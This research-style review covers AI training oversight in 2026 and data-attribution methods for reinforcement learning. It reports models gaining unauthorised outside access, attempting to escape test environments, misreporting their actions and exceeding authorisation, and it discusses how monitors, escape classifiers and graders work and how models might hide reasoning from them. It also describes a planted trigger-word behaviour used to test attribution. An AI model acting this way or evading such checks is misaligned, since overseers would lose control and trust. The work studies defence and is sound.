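People could check each new version of a policy before it acts, but only if new versions are fairly rare. Schaul and colleagues showed that a system can still learn well when it only occasionally updates the policy it acts with, so such checks may be possible despite policy churn, the rapid change of a policy during training.

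Theorists study how few times a system can change its policy and still learn efficiently. They measure efficiency by regret, the total reward the system loses compared with using the best policy from the start. The system has little data early on, so it should update its policy soon. Later, a few more results rarely make much difference, and each policy can run for much longer. With a million episodes, for example, a system could keep one policy throughout each of five stages, the first four lasting about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 episodes and the last covering the remainder.

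Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, use a staged method that gradually eliminates poor policies. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, they prove that

number of policy changes = O(HSA log log T)

with regret that grows roughly as √T. The O(…) leaves out a constant factor. They also prove that no algorithm with regret of this order can always manage with substantially fewer changes.

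The double logarithm grows slowly, from about 2.6 for a million steps to 3.3 for a trillion, but the factor HSA can be large. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, HSA is 4,000, so the formula gives more than 10,000 changes for a million steps, even before multiplying by the constant. For a language model, every possible conversation is a separate state, so the bound has no practical use.

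The theory also assumes that each new policy goes into use. If a reviewer rejects one, the system collects different data, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. With fewer policy changes, a harmful policy that the reviewer approves can also run for longer.

### Paused and restricted training in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing. Both companies then restricted reinforcement learning, although neither could fully explain or predict its models' behaviour.

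OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers trained and tested at a smaller scale. OpenAI also put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models and cut more of those programs off from the internet.

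OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default lets people stop a run before they understand it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

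Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of these environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic believes environments where cheating is easy, or where a task can't be solved honestly, can teach a model to misbehave. Pausing such an environment therefore stops it from producing bad training data, in addition to containing the model.

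Anthropic added a classifier to its security tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the post, argues that the alert is essential and that blocking alone would fail. The argument fits the supervision experiment, where the repeated attempts were the best evidence that something was wrong with the reward.

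OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, after a research model briefly gained limited internet access. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI describes the idea as a goal and admits that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be difficult.

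The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out several of the proposed measures:

- People and AI agents review the training data and check its quality, and developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
- Developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Developers use saved versions of the model to look for ways out of its restricted environment.
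- Transcripts go into storage that nobody can later alter.
- A live monitor can alert someone on call and automatically pause a run.

Another guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders lowered the reward for suspicious reasoning, the model could increase its reward by hiding that reasoning, and monitors would lose a useful source of evidence. Penalising the exploits themselves carries some of the same risk, because graders can penalise only the ones they catch.

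In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi notes that the guidelines also call for written dissent, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to roll a model back. He welcomes these measures but wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He also doubts that the full list would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

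News came the same day that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. thezvi quotes a report that the company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. The cancellation was close to a rollback, because OpenAI had kept the earlier model and could discard the later training without first finding out which rollouts had caused the problem.

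OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, without internet access, according to the Reuters journalist Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research nevertheless found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

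On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. It will have access to saved versions of models, relevant training data and records of interventions in training, so its assessment depends on the kinds of records discussed in the previous section. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

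Two weeks later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The delay applies to pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Hours after the announcement, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. The requirements at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify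 OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code.

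## Can an experience's effect on later data be ignored?

In the earlier example, the video app showed a user a cooking video for the first time, and the next round of data contained forty more. A developer who wants to know how that first video affected the final policy has to decide whether to include the effects of the forty later ones.

Under fixed-log replay, she removes the first video's update and retrains on everything else as recorded, including the forty videos. Under recollection, she also removes the update but lets the changed app choose its own videos from then on, which might include five cooking videos or none.

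Replay needs only the log and a computer, while re-collection also needs the environment. When that environment includes users, developers can't rerun last month with the same people watching something else. Replay would therefore save developers a lot of trouble if it gave roughly the same answer as re-collection.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) works out when an experience's effect on later data can be ignored. The paper gives each experience a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its effect on the learner. Setting the weight to 0 suppresses the update, but the experience still happened and stays in the log. Recollection then holds everything up to and including that experience fixed and lets everything after it vary. If later data don't depend on the learner, as in supervised or offline learning, recollection gives the same answer as replay averaged over the possible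 later data.

### A two-round example

A small example shows how far apart the answers can be. A learner chooses between two options, arm 1 and arm 0, and its whole policy is one number θ, the probability of choosing arm 1. Rege uses this update rule:

logit(θₜ₊₁) = logit(θₜ) + η wₜ Rₜ × (1{Aₜ = 1}/θₜ − 1{Aₜ = 0}/(1 − θₜ))

Here logit(θ) means log(θ/(1 − θ)), η is the learning rate, w is the weight, R is the reward (0 or 1) and A is the chosen arm. A reward for arm 1 raises θ, a reward for arm 0 lowers it, and no reward leaves it unchanged. The rule divides by the probability of the chosen arm, so a reward for an unlikely choice moves the policy further.

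Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and θ starts at 0.5. Arm 1 succeeds 40% of the time and arm 0 succeeds 80% of the time. In round 1 the learner tries arm 1 and it succeeds. Its logit rises from 0 to 0.5/0.5 = 1, which raises θ to 0.731. The learner now favours the worse arm. If we suppress the update, θ stays at 0.5.

One more round follows. The table gives the final policy's expected reward, 0.4θ + 0.8(1 − θ), after each possible result. It combines the two results that give no reward, since neither changes the policy.

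| Round 2 | Probability, original | Probability, suppressed | Final reward, original | Final reward, suppressed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward 1 | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.463 | 0.508 | 0.045 |
| Either arm, reward 0 | 0.492 | 0.400 | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.092 |
| Arm 0, reward 1 | 0.215 | 0.400 | 0.681 | 0.692 | 0.011 |

Suppose the log records that the learner chose arm 0 in round 2 and received a reward. Replaying that log with the lucky success suppressed raises the final expected reward by 0.011. The gain is small because the original learner gave arm 0 a low probability, so the round 2 reward shifted it strongly back toward arm 0 and nearly undid the damage from the lucky success, a correction that replay keeps in place.

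Because other futures were possible, we weight the three gains by their original probabilities, which gives an average replay effect of 0.061. Under recollection, the suppressed learner also chooses arm 0 more often (50% of the time instead of 27%), so it is more likely to discover that the arm is good. The average final reward rises from 0.5317 to 0.6185, a gain of 0.087.

Changed data accounts for 0.026 of the effect, the difference between 0.087 and 0.061. But a developer with a single log would see only the 0.011, about an eighth of the full effect. Most of her error comes from having a log of only one possible future.

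### Splitting the effect

Rege proves that the same split holds in general for small changes in an experience's weight:

effect under recollection = average replay effect + Σ_c Q̇(c) × F(c)

The sum covers every possible future c. Q̇(c) is the rate at which that future's probability changes with the weight, and F(c) is the final score it leads to. When the update is completely suppressed, as in the example, the sum instead uses the full change in each probability and the scores of the learner that skipped the update.

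The correction is zero if the change in the learner doesn't affect the probability of any future, or if every future ends with the same score. It is large when the change makes the learner more likely to encounter data that lead to a much higher or lower score. For the cooking video, the correction depends on how many of the forty later videos would have disappeared and how much they affected the final policy.

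In general, more replay can't determine this term. Rege imagines an analyst who has all the information replay could provide. She knows how likely each future was under the original learner, and how the final score would change with the experience's weight if the learner were forced through any of those futures. He then constructs systems for which this information is identical but the experience's effects under recollection differ.

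The construction has two rounds. The learner's internal state is 0 after a normal first update and −1 if that update is suppressed. In round 2, the environment returns 1 with probability σ(γ × state) and 0 otherwise, and this number is the final score. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, and γ is a property of the environment.

With the state at 0, the environment returns a 1 half the time, whatever the value of γ. Replay always ends at the recorded value, so the replay effect is zero. But suppression lowers the chance of a 1 to 0.12 if γ is 2 and raises it to 0.88 if γ is −2. The analyst has the same information in both cases, so they can't tell whether the first experience was helpful or harmful.

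### When the log contains enough

The environment in that proof reacts directly to the learner's internal state, whereas most environments react only to its actions. For these environments, Rege shows that the missing term can be obtained from the log, provided the learner's parameters affect later data only through known action probabilities. The situations and rewards may depend on everything recorded so far, including past actions.

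The changed probability of any future is then

new probability = old probability × ∏ₛ π_new(aₛ | xₛ) / π_old(aₛ | xₛ)

where the product covers the later actions a, taken in situations x. The environment's own probabilities are the same above and below the line, so they cancel. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to a changed learner. In the two-round example, a future with arm 0 in round 2 counts 0.5/0.269 = 1.86 times. The original probability of arm 0 with a reward was 0.215, and 0.215 × 1.86 = 0.4, as in the table.

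Like any such weighting, the method needs overlap, which means that any future the changed learner could produce must also have been possible for the original one. The developer also needs the update rule. The logged action probabilities give her the denominator of each fraction, but to get the numerator she has to replay the changed learner and calculate how likely it would have been to take each logged action. She must also be able to compute the final score from the data, which in the example means estimating how often each arm succeeds.

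Training on mathematics problems with an automatic checker seems to fit these conditions well. The problems are fixed, the checker uses only the answer, and the training software has the probabilities. Video recommendation can also fit when video makers respond to past recommendations, if the log includes those recommendations.

A supervisor who inspects the policy before it acts, as in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, is harder to include because her response depends directly on the parameters. A developer who knows the supervisor's rule can calculate that response. Otherwise, the problem is the same as with the unknown γ, and Rege proves that no amount of data from the original system would solve it.

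Even where the conditions hold, the theorem describes the full distribution of possible futures, and one training run is a single draw from it. As with any long rollout, the multiplied weights also soon become too unstable to use. The theorem won't often give a developer a usable number for a long run, so I would treat it mainly as a guide to what is worth recording.

### When replay gets the sign wrong

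In the two-round example, replay was too low but had the right sign. Rege proves that the sign can also be wrong.

In the paper's informal account, a learner tries a poor arm, receives no reward and so moves towards the better one. That can't happen under the update rule above, because a reward of 0 makes the step zero. In the proof, the learner instead starts with θ = 0.25, chooses arm 1 and receives a reward, and a learning rate of about 0.27 raises θ to exactly 0.5. Arm 1 always gives a reward, arm 0 nearly always does, and the learning rate in round 2 is greater than 1.

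Suppose the rate is 2, arm 0 has a success rate of 0.99, and we measure the final probability of choosing arm 1. If the first reward had counted slightly more, θ would have been slightly above 0.5 at the start of round 2.

If the data from round 2 is held fixed, raising θ before that round usually lowers the final θ. If the recorded choice was arm 1, the higher θ makes that choice more likely, so its reward raises θ by a smaller step, and the step shrinks by more than the initial increase. If the recorded choice was arm 0, the higher θ makes that choice less likely, so its reward pushes θ further down. On average, each 0.01 added to θ before round 2 lowers the final θ by about 0.0007.

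With recollection, the learner chooses again. This second choice nearly decides the outcome, because a reward moves θ to about 0.98 if the learner chose arm 1 and about 0.02 if it chose arm 0. A higher θ makes arm 1 more likely, so each 0.01 increase in θ now adds about 0.009 to the final value. A developer who filtered data by average replay effect would discard an experience that was leading the learner to the better arm.

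She wouldn't lose much by it in this case. The arms differ by only 0.01 in success rate, so the effects on expected reward still have opposite signs but are a hundred times smaller. The learner is also extremely sensitive, since one reward is enough to make it almost certain. The theorem shows that replay can't be trusted in every system, but it doesn't show that replay fails in ordinary ones.

### Smaller steps, more rounds

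Rege also shows that, for the two-armed learner, replay becomes relatively more accurate as the learning rate η shrinks. If the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and η is small enough, the gap between recollection and average replay is of order η², while the replay effect shrinks only in proportion to η.

In the two-round example, cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the average replay effect from 0.061 to 0.0097 and the correction from 0.026 to 0.0003. The correction therefore falls from 42% of the replay effect to 3%.

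Unfortunately, systems with small learning rates usually train for many rounds. With a constant rate, Rege's bound on the gap is

L(T − t)²η² / (16c³)

where T − t is the number of rounds left, c is how far the probabilities stay from 0 and 1, and L limits how quickly the final score changes with the policy. Take c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and the final θ as the score, so that L = 1. With one round left, the bound is about 0.006. With ten left it is 0.625, although the proof limits the replay effect itself to 0.025.

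This bound is a worst case, and the actual gap may be far smaller. But halving the learning rate and training for twice as long leaves the bound unchanged, so a small learning rate doesn't justify ignoring the effect on later data in a long run.

Rege also describes an intermediate option, in which the changed learner affects the data for the next L rounds, after which the data follow the distribution they would have had under the original learner. With L = 0 this is average replay, and with L equal to all the remaining rounds it is recollection. The error is the sum of the corrections from the omitted rounds. Rege interprets the one-round scores of Hu and colleagues as a practical substitute for a small L with a nearby target. This makes the meaning of the scores clearer but does not guarantee that the omitted rounds are unimportant.

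### Following an experience across rounds

The paper has no trained neural networks, so its theorems don't establish how large the correction is in practice. *RL-IF* provides some evidence from PPO. It uses a definition close to recollection, in which an experience's effect is the change in a final target when one use of that experience is removed and training continues, including any change in later sampling.

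Retraining for every experience would take too long, so the method estimates how a small change in the parameters would travel through the rest of training. Let Δ be the difference between the changed and original parameters. At each update in a later round,

Δ_new = A × Δ_previous + B × Δ_start

The first term is the optimisation effect. Two slightly different networks have slightly different gradients even on identical data, so the gap between them can grow or shrink. A is the identity matrix minus the learning rate times the loss's average curvature over the batch.

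The second term is the sampling effect. It uses Δ_start, the difference at the start of the round, because the policy at that point collects the round's data. B combines each record's gradient with the rate at which that record's probability changes with the parameters.

With a single parameter, suppose Δ_start is 0.10, A is 0.9 and B is −0.02. The first update gives 0.09 − 0.002 = 0.088, and the second gives 0.9 × 0.088 − 0.002 = 0.0772. Ignoring sampling would give 0.09 and 0.081. At the end of training, the method multiplies Δ by the gradient of the target. It can score all the records in one pass by working backwards from the target.

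In LunarLander, *RL-IF* found that some records that helped stabilise the spacecraft looked harmful over one round but were useful over several. Other records showed the reverse. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

These cases are a good reason to look beyond a single round, but they don't show that changes in the data matter. A parameter change can do harm at first and help later even when every record after it stays the same. How many rounds to follow and whether to gather new data are separate choices.

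### Almost no difference on two robots

The more direct evidence comes from removing data and retraining with fresh rollouts. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the researchers chose 100 random groups of 4,096 records. They retrained 32 times without each group and compared the average change in the target with the sum of the group's scores. On FrozenLake, the small grid with holes, they removed individual records and used 256 retraining runs.

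The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The robot correlations are between rankings, while the FrozenLake correlations are between the values themselves.

| Environment | Both terms | Optimisation only | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.055 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.138 |
| FrozenLake | 0.687 | 0.461 | 0.538 |

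Including the sampling term made practically no difference on the robots. Tracking the optimisation effect did improve on TracIn, although TracIn's score on Ant had a standard error of 0.102. Alone, these results might suggest that developers can ignore an experience's effect on later data.

However, the test covered only two training rounds. Removing a record from the first round could change only the second round's data, so the test could not include a chain like the one in the cooking example, where changed data change the policy and the policy changes the data again. Rege's bound is also tightest when one round is left.

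The sampling term in the experiments is also incomplete. In theory, B should reflect the joint probability of each state and action, but the researchers used only the probability of the action given the state. A robot that leans further forward visits different states, and the calculation omits that change. The near-identical scores therefore show only that this partial term did not improve the predictions, and the full sampling effect could be larger.

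Correlations of about 0.2 leave much of the variation unexplained. Some of it is surely noise, but some may come from effects the scores don't capture. Random groups of 4,096 records may also hide the experiences most likely to change later data. The first cooking video matters because it is unusual, and its influence could disappear in a large group of routine ones.

*RL-IF* also offers a theoretical reason for the small difference. It proves a bound under which the sampling effect grows only slowly relative to the optimisation effect. But the proof assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the experience. With a constant rate, the general form of the bound can grow exponentially.

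The proof also requires the product of the learning rate, the number of updates in a round and the maximum curvature to be below 1 in the first later round. For Ant, the paper lists a learning rate of 0.0001, 20 passes through the data and a measured curvature of 2,400. Each pass includes at least one update, so the product is at least 4.8, and the theorem does not seem to explain why the two scores nearly matched there.

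In FrozenLake, by contrast, including the sampling term raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687, and the optimisation-only version did worse than TracIn. The standard errors for those two were about 0.16, so the exact ranking may not hold up. Still, it makes sense that the sampling term helped, because FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times the one used for the robots. Rege's results suggest that changes in the data matter more when the steps are larger.

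The researchers also ran tests over up to five rounds, in which their scores agreed well with retraining, while TracIn did well only over one round. Those tests kept the later rollouts fixed, so they can't measure the sampling effect. An earlier workshop version of the project, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, also used fixed rollouts in its definition of influence, so Rege lists it as replay. The later definition requires recollection, but most of the evidence over more than two rounds is still about replay.

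### Filtering a recorded window

The same researchers built a filtering method called RINSE, which uses the optimisation term alone:

1. Ordinary PPO runs for up to five rounds, stopping early if performance drops.
2. The method scores every record from those rounds by its effect on a target based on the last policy.
3. It removes the most harmful records, typically up to 10% of the total.
4. Training returns to the policy from the start of the window and repeats the rounds on the remaining recorded data.

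Across six environments, RINSE needed about 43% fewer rollouts on average than PPO to reach the same performance. On Ant, its best average reward was 1,643, compared with 734 for PPO and 862 for the one-round filter of Hu and colleagues, though RINSE's figure varied a lot between runs. Scoring and retraining add 62–128% to the time per round, so using fewer rollouts doesn't always save time. RINSE took 64% of PPO's time on HalfCheetah but 116% on FrozenLake.

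In a test on making GPT-Neo less toxic, the method was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter. The researchers found no loss of fluency or variety when comparing text at the same level of toxicity.

RINSE retrains on rollouts it has already recorded, so these gains are not further evidence that the sampling effect is negligible. Within each window, the method itself is a replay, which makes a replay score the right one to use. A developer who wants to improve training this way can ignore how removing records would have changed the data collected in that window. But that effect matters to someone asking whether the app would have come to recommend so much cooking without that first video.

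### An experiment that could decide

The theorems and the measurements are compatible. Rege proves that replay must fail in some systems and becomes accurate in others. *RL-IF* found two systems in which an approximate sampling correction was useless over two rounds, and one in which it helped. Its method doesn't contradict the theorem about replay information, because the sampling term also uses how action probabilities change with the parameters, which is not part of that information.

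My guess is that replay is good enough for choosing data over a few rounds with small steps, and that it often misses rare discoveries early in a long run. Nobody has tested the second part properly. The test would be expensive but fairly simple to design in a simulator:

1. Save the learner just before it updates on a chosen experience.
2. Continue normal training many times from that point, recording all the later data.
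3. Replay each of those recordings without the chosen update.
4. Continue training many times without the update, letting the learner gather its own data.

The average replay effect is the average final score in step 3 minus that in step 2. The effect under recollection is step 4 minus step 2, and the correction is step 4 minus step 3, which requires no formula for the sampling effect. Researchers could repeat this over 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 rounds at several learning rates, using both ordinary experiences and first successes with a rarely tried action. If the correction stayed small relative to the replay effect even for the first successes at 50 rounds, developers could safely use replay, which takes less compute. If it kept growing, a replay score from early in training would do little to explain why the final system behaves as it does.

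## Do attribution scores find the cause of a behaviour?

Suppose the developer of the video app chooses a counterfactual, scores every past recommendation, and finds that a cooking video from 3 May scores highest. The video may score highest only because the app made unusually large updates that day and her method gives high scores to anything from such a day. In that case, the same video would have scored highest if she had asked about football, and choosing a better counterfactual would not reveal the problem.

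Researchers test attribution methods by planting a behaviour and checking whether the method finds the training examples that produced it. They do this because ordinary training data come with no record of which examples caused a behaviour, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out.

### A planted nonsense word

Nautiyal did this for GRPO with a test called BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A language model with 1.5 billion parameters had a short supervised warm-up on ten examples, then 1,000 steps of GRPO with four prompts per step and four answers per prompt, or 16,000 rollouts in total. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus of 8 points if they contained QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus, about 9% of all rollouts, are the known cause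 of the behaviour.

Nautiyal ran the training with three random seeds and otherwise identical settings. The final models gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

The evidence that the bonus caused the behaviour comes from earlier runs. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour on the test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. But the bonus was available throughout training in those runs, and they predate the checks Nautiyal used to catch faulty runs. In one of them, the model still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time after the boosted rollouts were removed, because it had already learned the association during the warm-up.

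### Gradient size with no target

Each method had to pick as many rollouts as had received the bonus. The table shows the share of its picks that were correct.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn at saved checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| GAS (TracIn with all gradients scaled to the same length) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| A simplified version of TRAK, another gradient method | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
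| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The first three methods scored more than four times chance. The fourth ranks training steps only by the size of their gradients and uses no information about QZXBT, yet it outscored all three on two of the seeds.

Picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps would have scored between 0.43 and 0.47, better than anything in the table. Among rollouts from those steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, so the methods identified when the model was learning but not which rollouts caused it to learn the word. The test computed one gradient per step and so gave all 16 rollouts in a step the same score. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58.

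A baseline modelled on the one-round framework of Hu and colleagues scored zero because it covered only late rollouts and the cause occurred earlier.

### Why GRPO produces this confound

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first answer's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73. If the first answer earns a bonus of 8 instead, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so its advantage is still 6 ÷ 3.46 = 1.73.

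Every group with unequal rewards therefore produces advantages on a similar scale, and a group with equal rewards produces none. The size of a step's gradient mostly reflects how many of its groups had unequal rewards. The planted bonus made rewards unequal even when all four answers contained QZXBT, because only some of the answers were eligible for it. Large gradients therefore indicated which steps had the bonus, but not what the bonus was for.

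*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) makes the same point with a worked example. Adding one artificial answer with a reward of 0 to a group of four correct answers raises each correct answer's advantage from zero to about 0.45.

Some developers use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents it as a fix for a different problem, the extra weight GRPO gives to prompts the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the expected gradient for a prompt with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it. So under GRPO, a prompt the model solves 1% of the time counts a fifth as much as one it solves half the time, and under Dr. GRPO it counts a twenty-fifth as much.

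Leaving out the division probably wouldn't remove the confound. The rollout with the 8-point bonus would have an advantage of 6 instead of 0.75, so the steps with the bonus might stand out even more.

### Fluency and unstable results

Nautiyal computed a gradient for each answer at step 100 to tell rollouts within a step apart. The training logs kept only fingerprints of the text, so Nautiyal had the saved models generate new answers. Nautiyal then paired answers to the same prompt, one with QZXBT and one without, and counted how often a method ranked the right one higher.

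By then, 82–93% of the answers contained QZXBT, so the model gave a low probability to answers without it. The average log-probability of an answer's words, which Nautiyal calls fluency, could therefore identify the planted behaviour without any gradients. On seed 2, fluency ranked 72.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 72.1% for gradient size and 66.9% for GAS. On all three seeds, it did at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same answers.

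After a correction for fluency, the results were as follows, with 0.5 as chance.

| Seed | Gradient direction (GAS) | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

A researcher could have reported from seed 1 alone that direction identifies the right rollouts and size does not, or from seed 0 alone that the opposite is true. When the seed 1 model wrote a new set of answers, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly above chance.

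Attribution is unstable in supervised learning too. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) notes that retraining on identical data generally produces a different model, and *f-INE* (2025) found that influence scores change with the random seed. Averaging over seeds helps but is slow. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples from the training data of a small language model. Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because each run also gathers different data.

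One result did hold on all three seeds. QZXBT is a small part of a long answer, so Nautiyal took the gradient of that word alone and compared it with a target built from answers in which the model had used the word. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When Nautiyal instead built the target by artificially placing the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero on two seeds and −0.11 on the third. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole answers, but a habit such as flattery has no single word to score.

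### A checklist for attribution studies

Nautiyal proposes six checks:

- Rank the data by gradient size with no target, and require the method to beat that ranking.
- Work out the chance score and the best possible score before deciding what counts as success.
- Confirm that the stored gradients cover the parameters involved. An early version of Nautiyal's own code covered only about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary and missed the trigger word.
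- Build the target from text in which the behaviour really occurs.
- Compare the method with fluency, and correct for fluency.
- Repeat the test with several seeds and several sets of answers from each model.

A gradient-based attribution method that seems to find examples teaching the same skill may only be finding examples with the same answer format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. The corrected cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for questions from different benchmarks in similar formats, and about zero for the same questions in dissimilar formats. They tested supervised examples, and they accept that training on a matching format can improve benchmark scores.

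BehaviorTrace is by one independent researcher and covers one small model, one training algorithm and an artificial behaviour. A text search for QZXBT would have found nearly all the boosted rollouts, so the test can't measure how much attribution would add when the cause is harder to recognise. Nautiyal also applied the fluency correction to only one of the targeted methods. The case for the checklist is still strong, because if a method can't beat gradient size on a planted word, there is little reason to trust it on anything subtler.

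### Probes and a concentrated cause

Attribution has worked better on a behaviour that nobody planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The 378,341 pairs were fixed in advance, as in offline reinforcement learning, so retraining without some of them is a fair test of whether they caused the behaviour.

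After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used a probe, a direction in the model's internal activity:

1. They fed harmful and harmless answers to the model from before DPO, and averaged the difference in its internal activity.
2. They computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair.
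3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences pointed in the same direction.

They then removed the top pairs and retrained the model. The model trained on all the pairs gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time on the test prompts.

| Pairs removed | Random choice | Gradients (LESS) | Toxicity rated by a language model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
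| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

The probe did best only when the most pairs were removed, but ranking the pairs with it cost about $30, against $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. Many of the top-ranked pairs were plainly mislabelled: the answer marked as preferred complied with a harmful request. Swapping the labels of 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 1.7%.

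Retraining gives much better evidence of a cause than a plausible match between behaviour and training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models to web documents about villains and domination. The link is plausible, but as Nautiyal points out, it is a correlation.

Xiao and Aranguri examined only one behaviour in depth, and they note that nobody has tested the method on reinforcement learning from human feedback. BehaviorTrace didn't include probes.

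### Causes spread across the dataset

The same approach failed on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the newer OLMo 3 factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

The roughly 260,000 training pairs contained no obvious examples of this. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user asked for a reasonable update. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often (5.9%) than the rejected ones (6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy.

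Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the teacher models, which wrote the answers. In half the dataset, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

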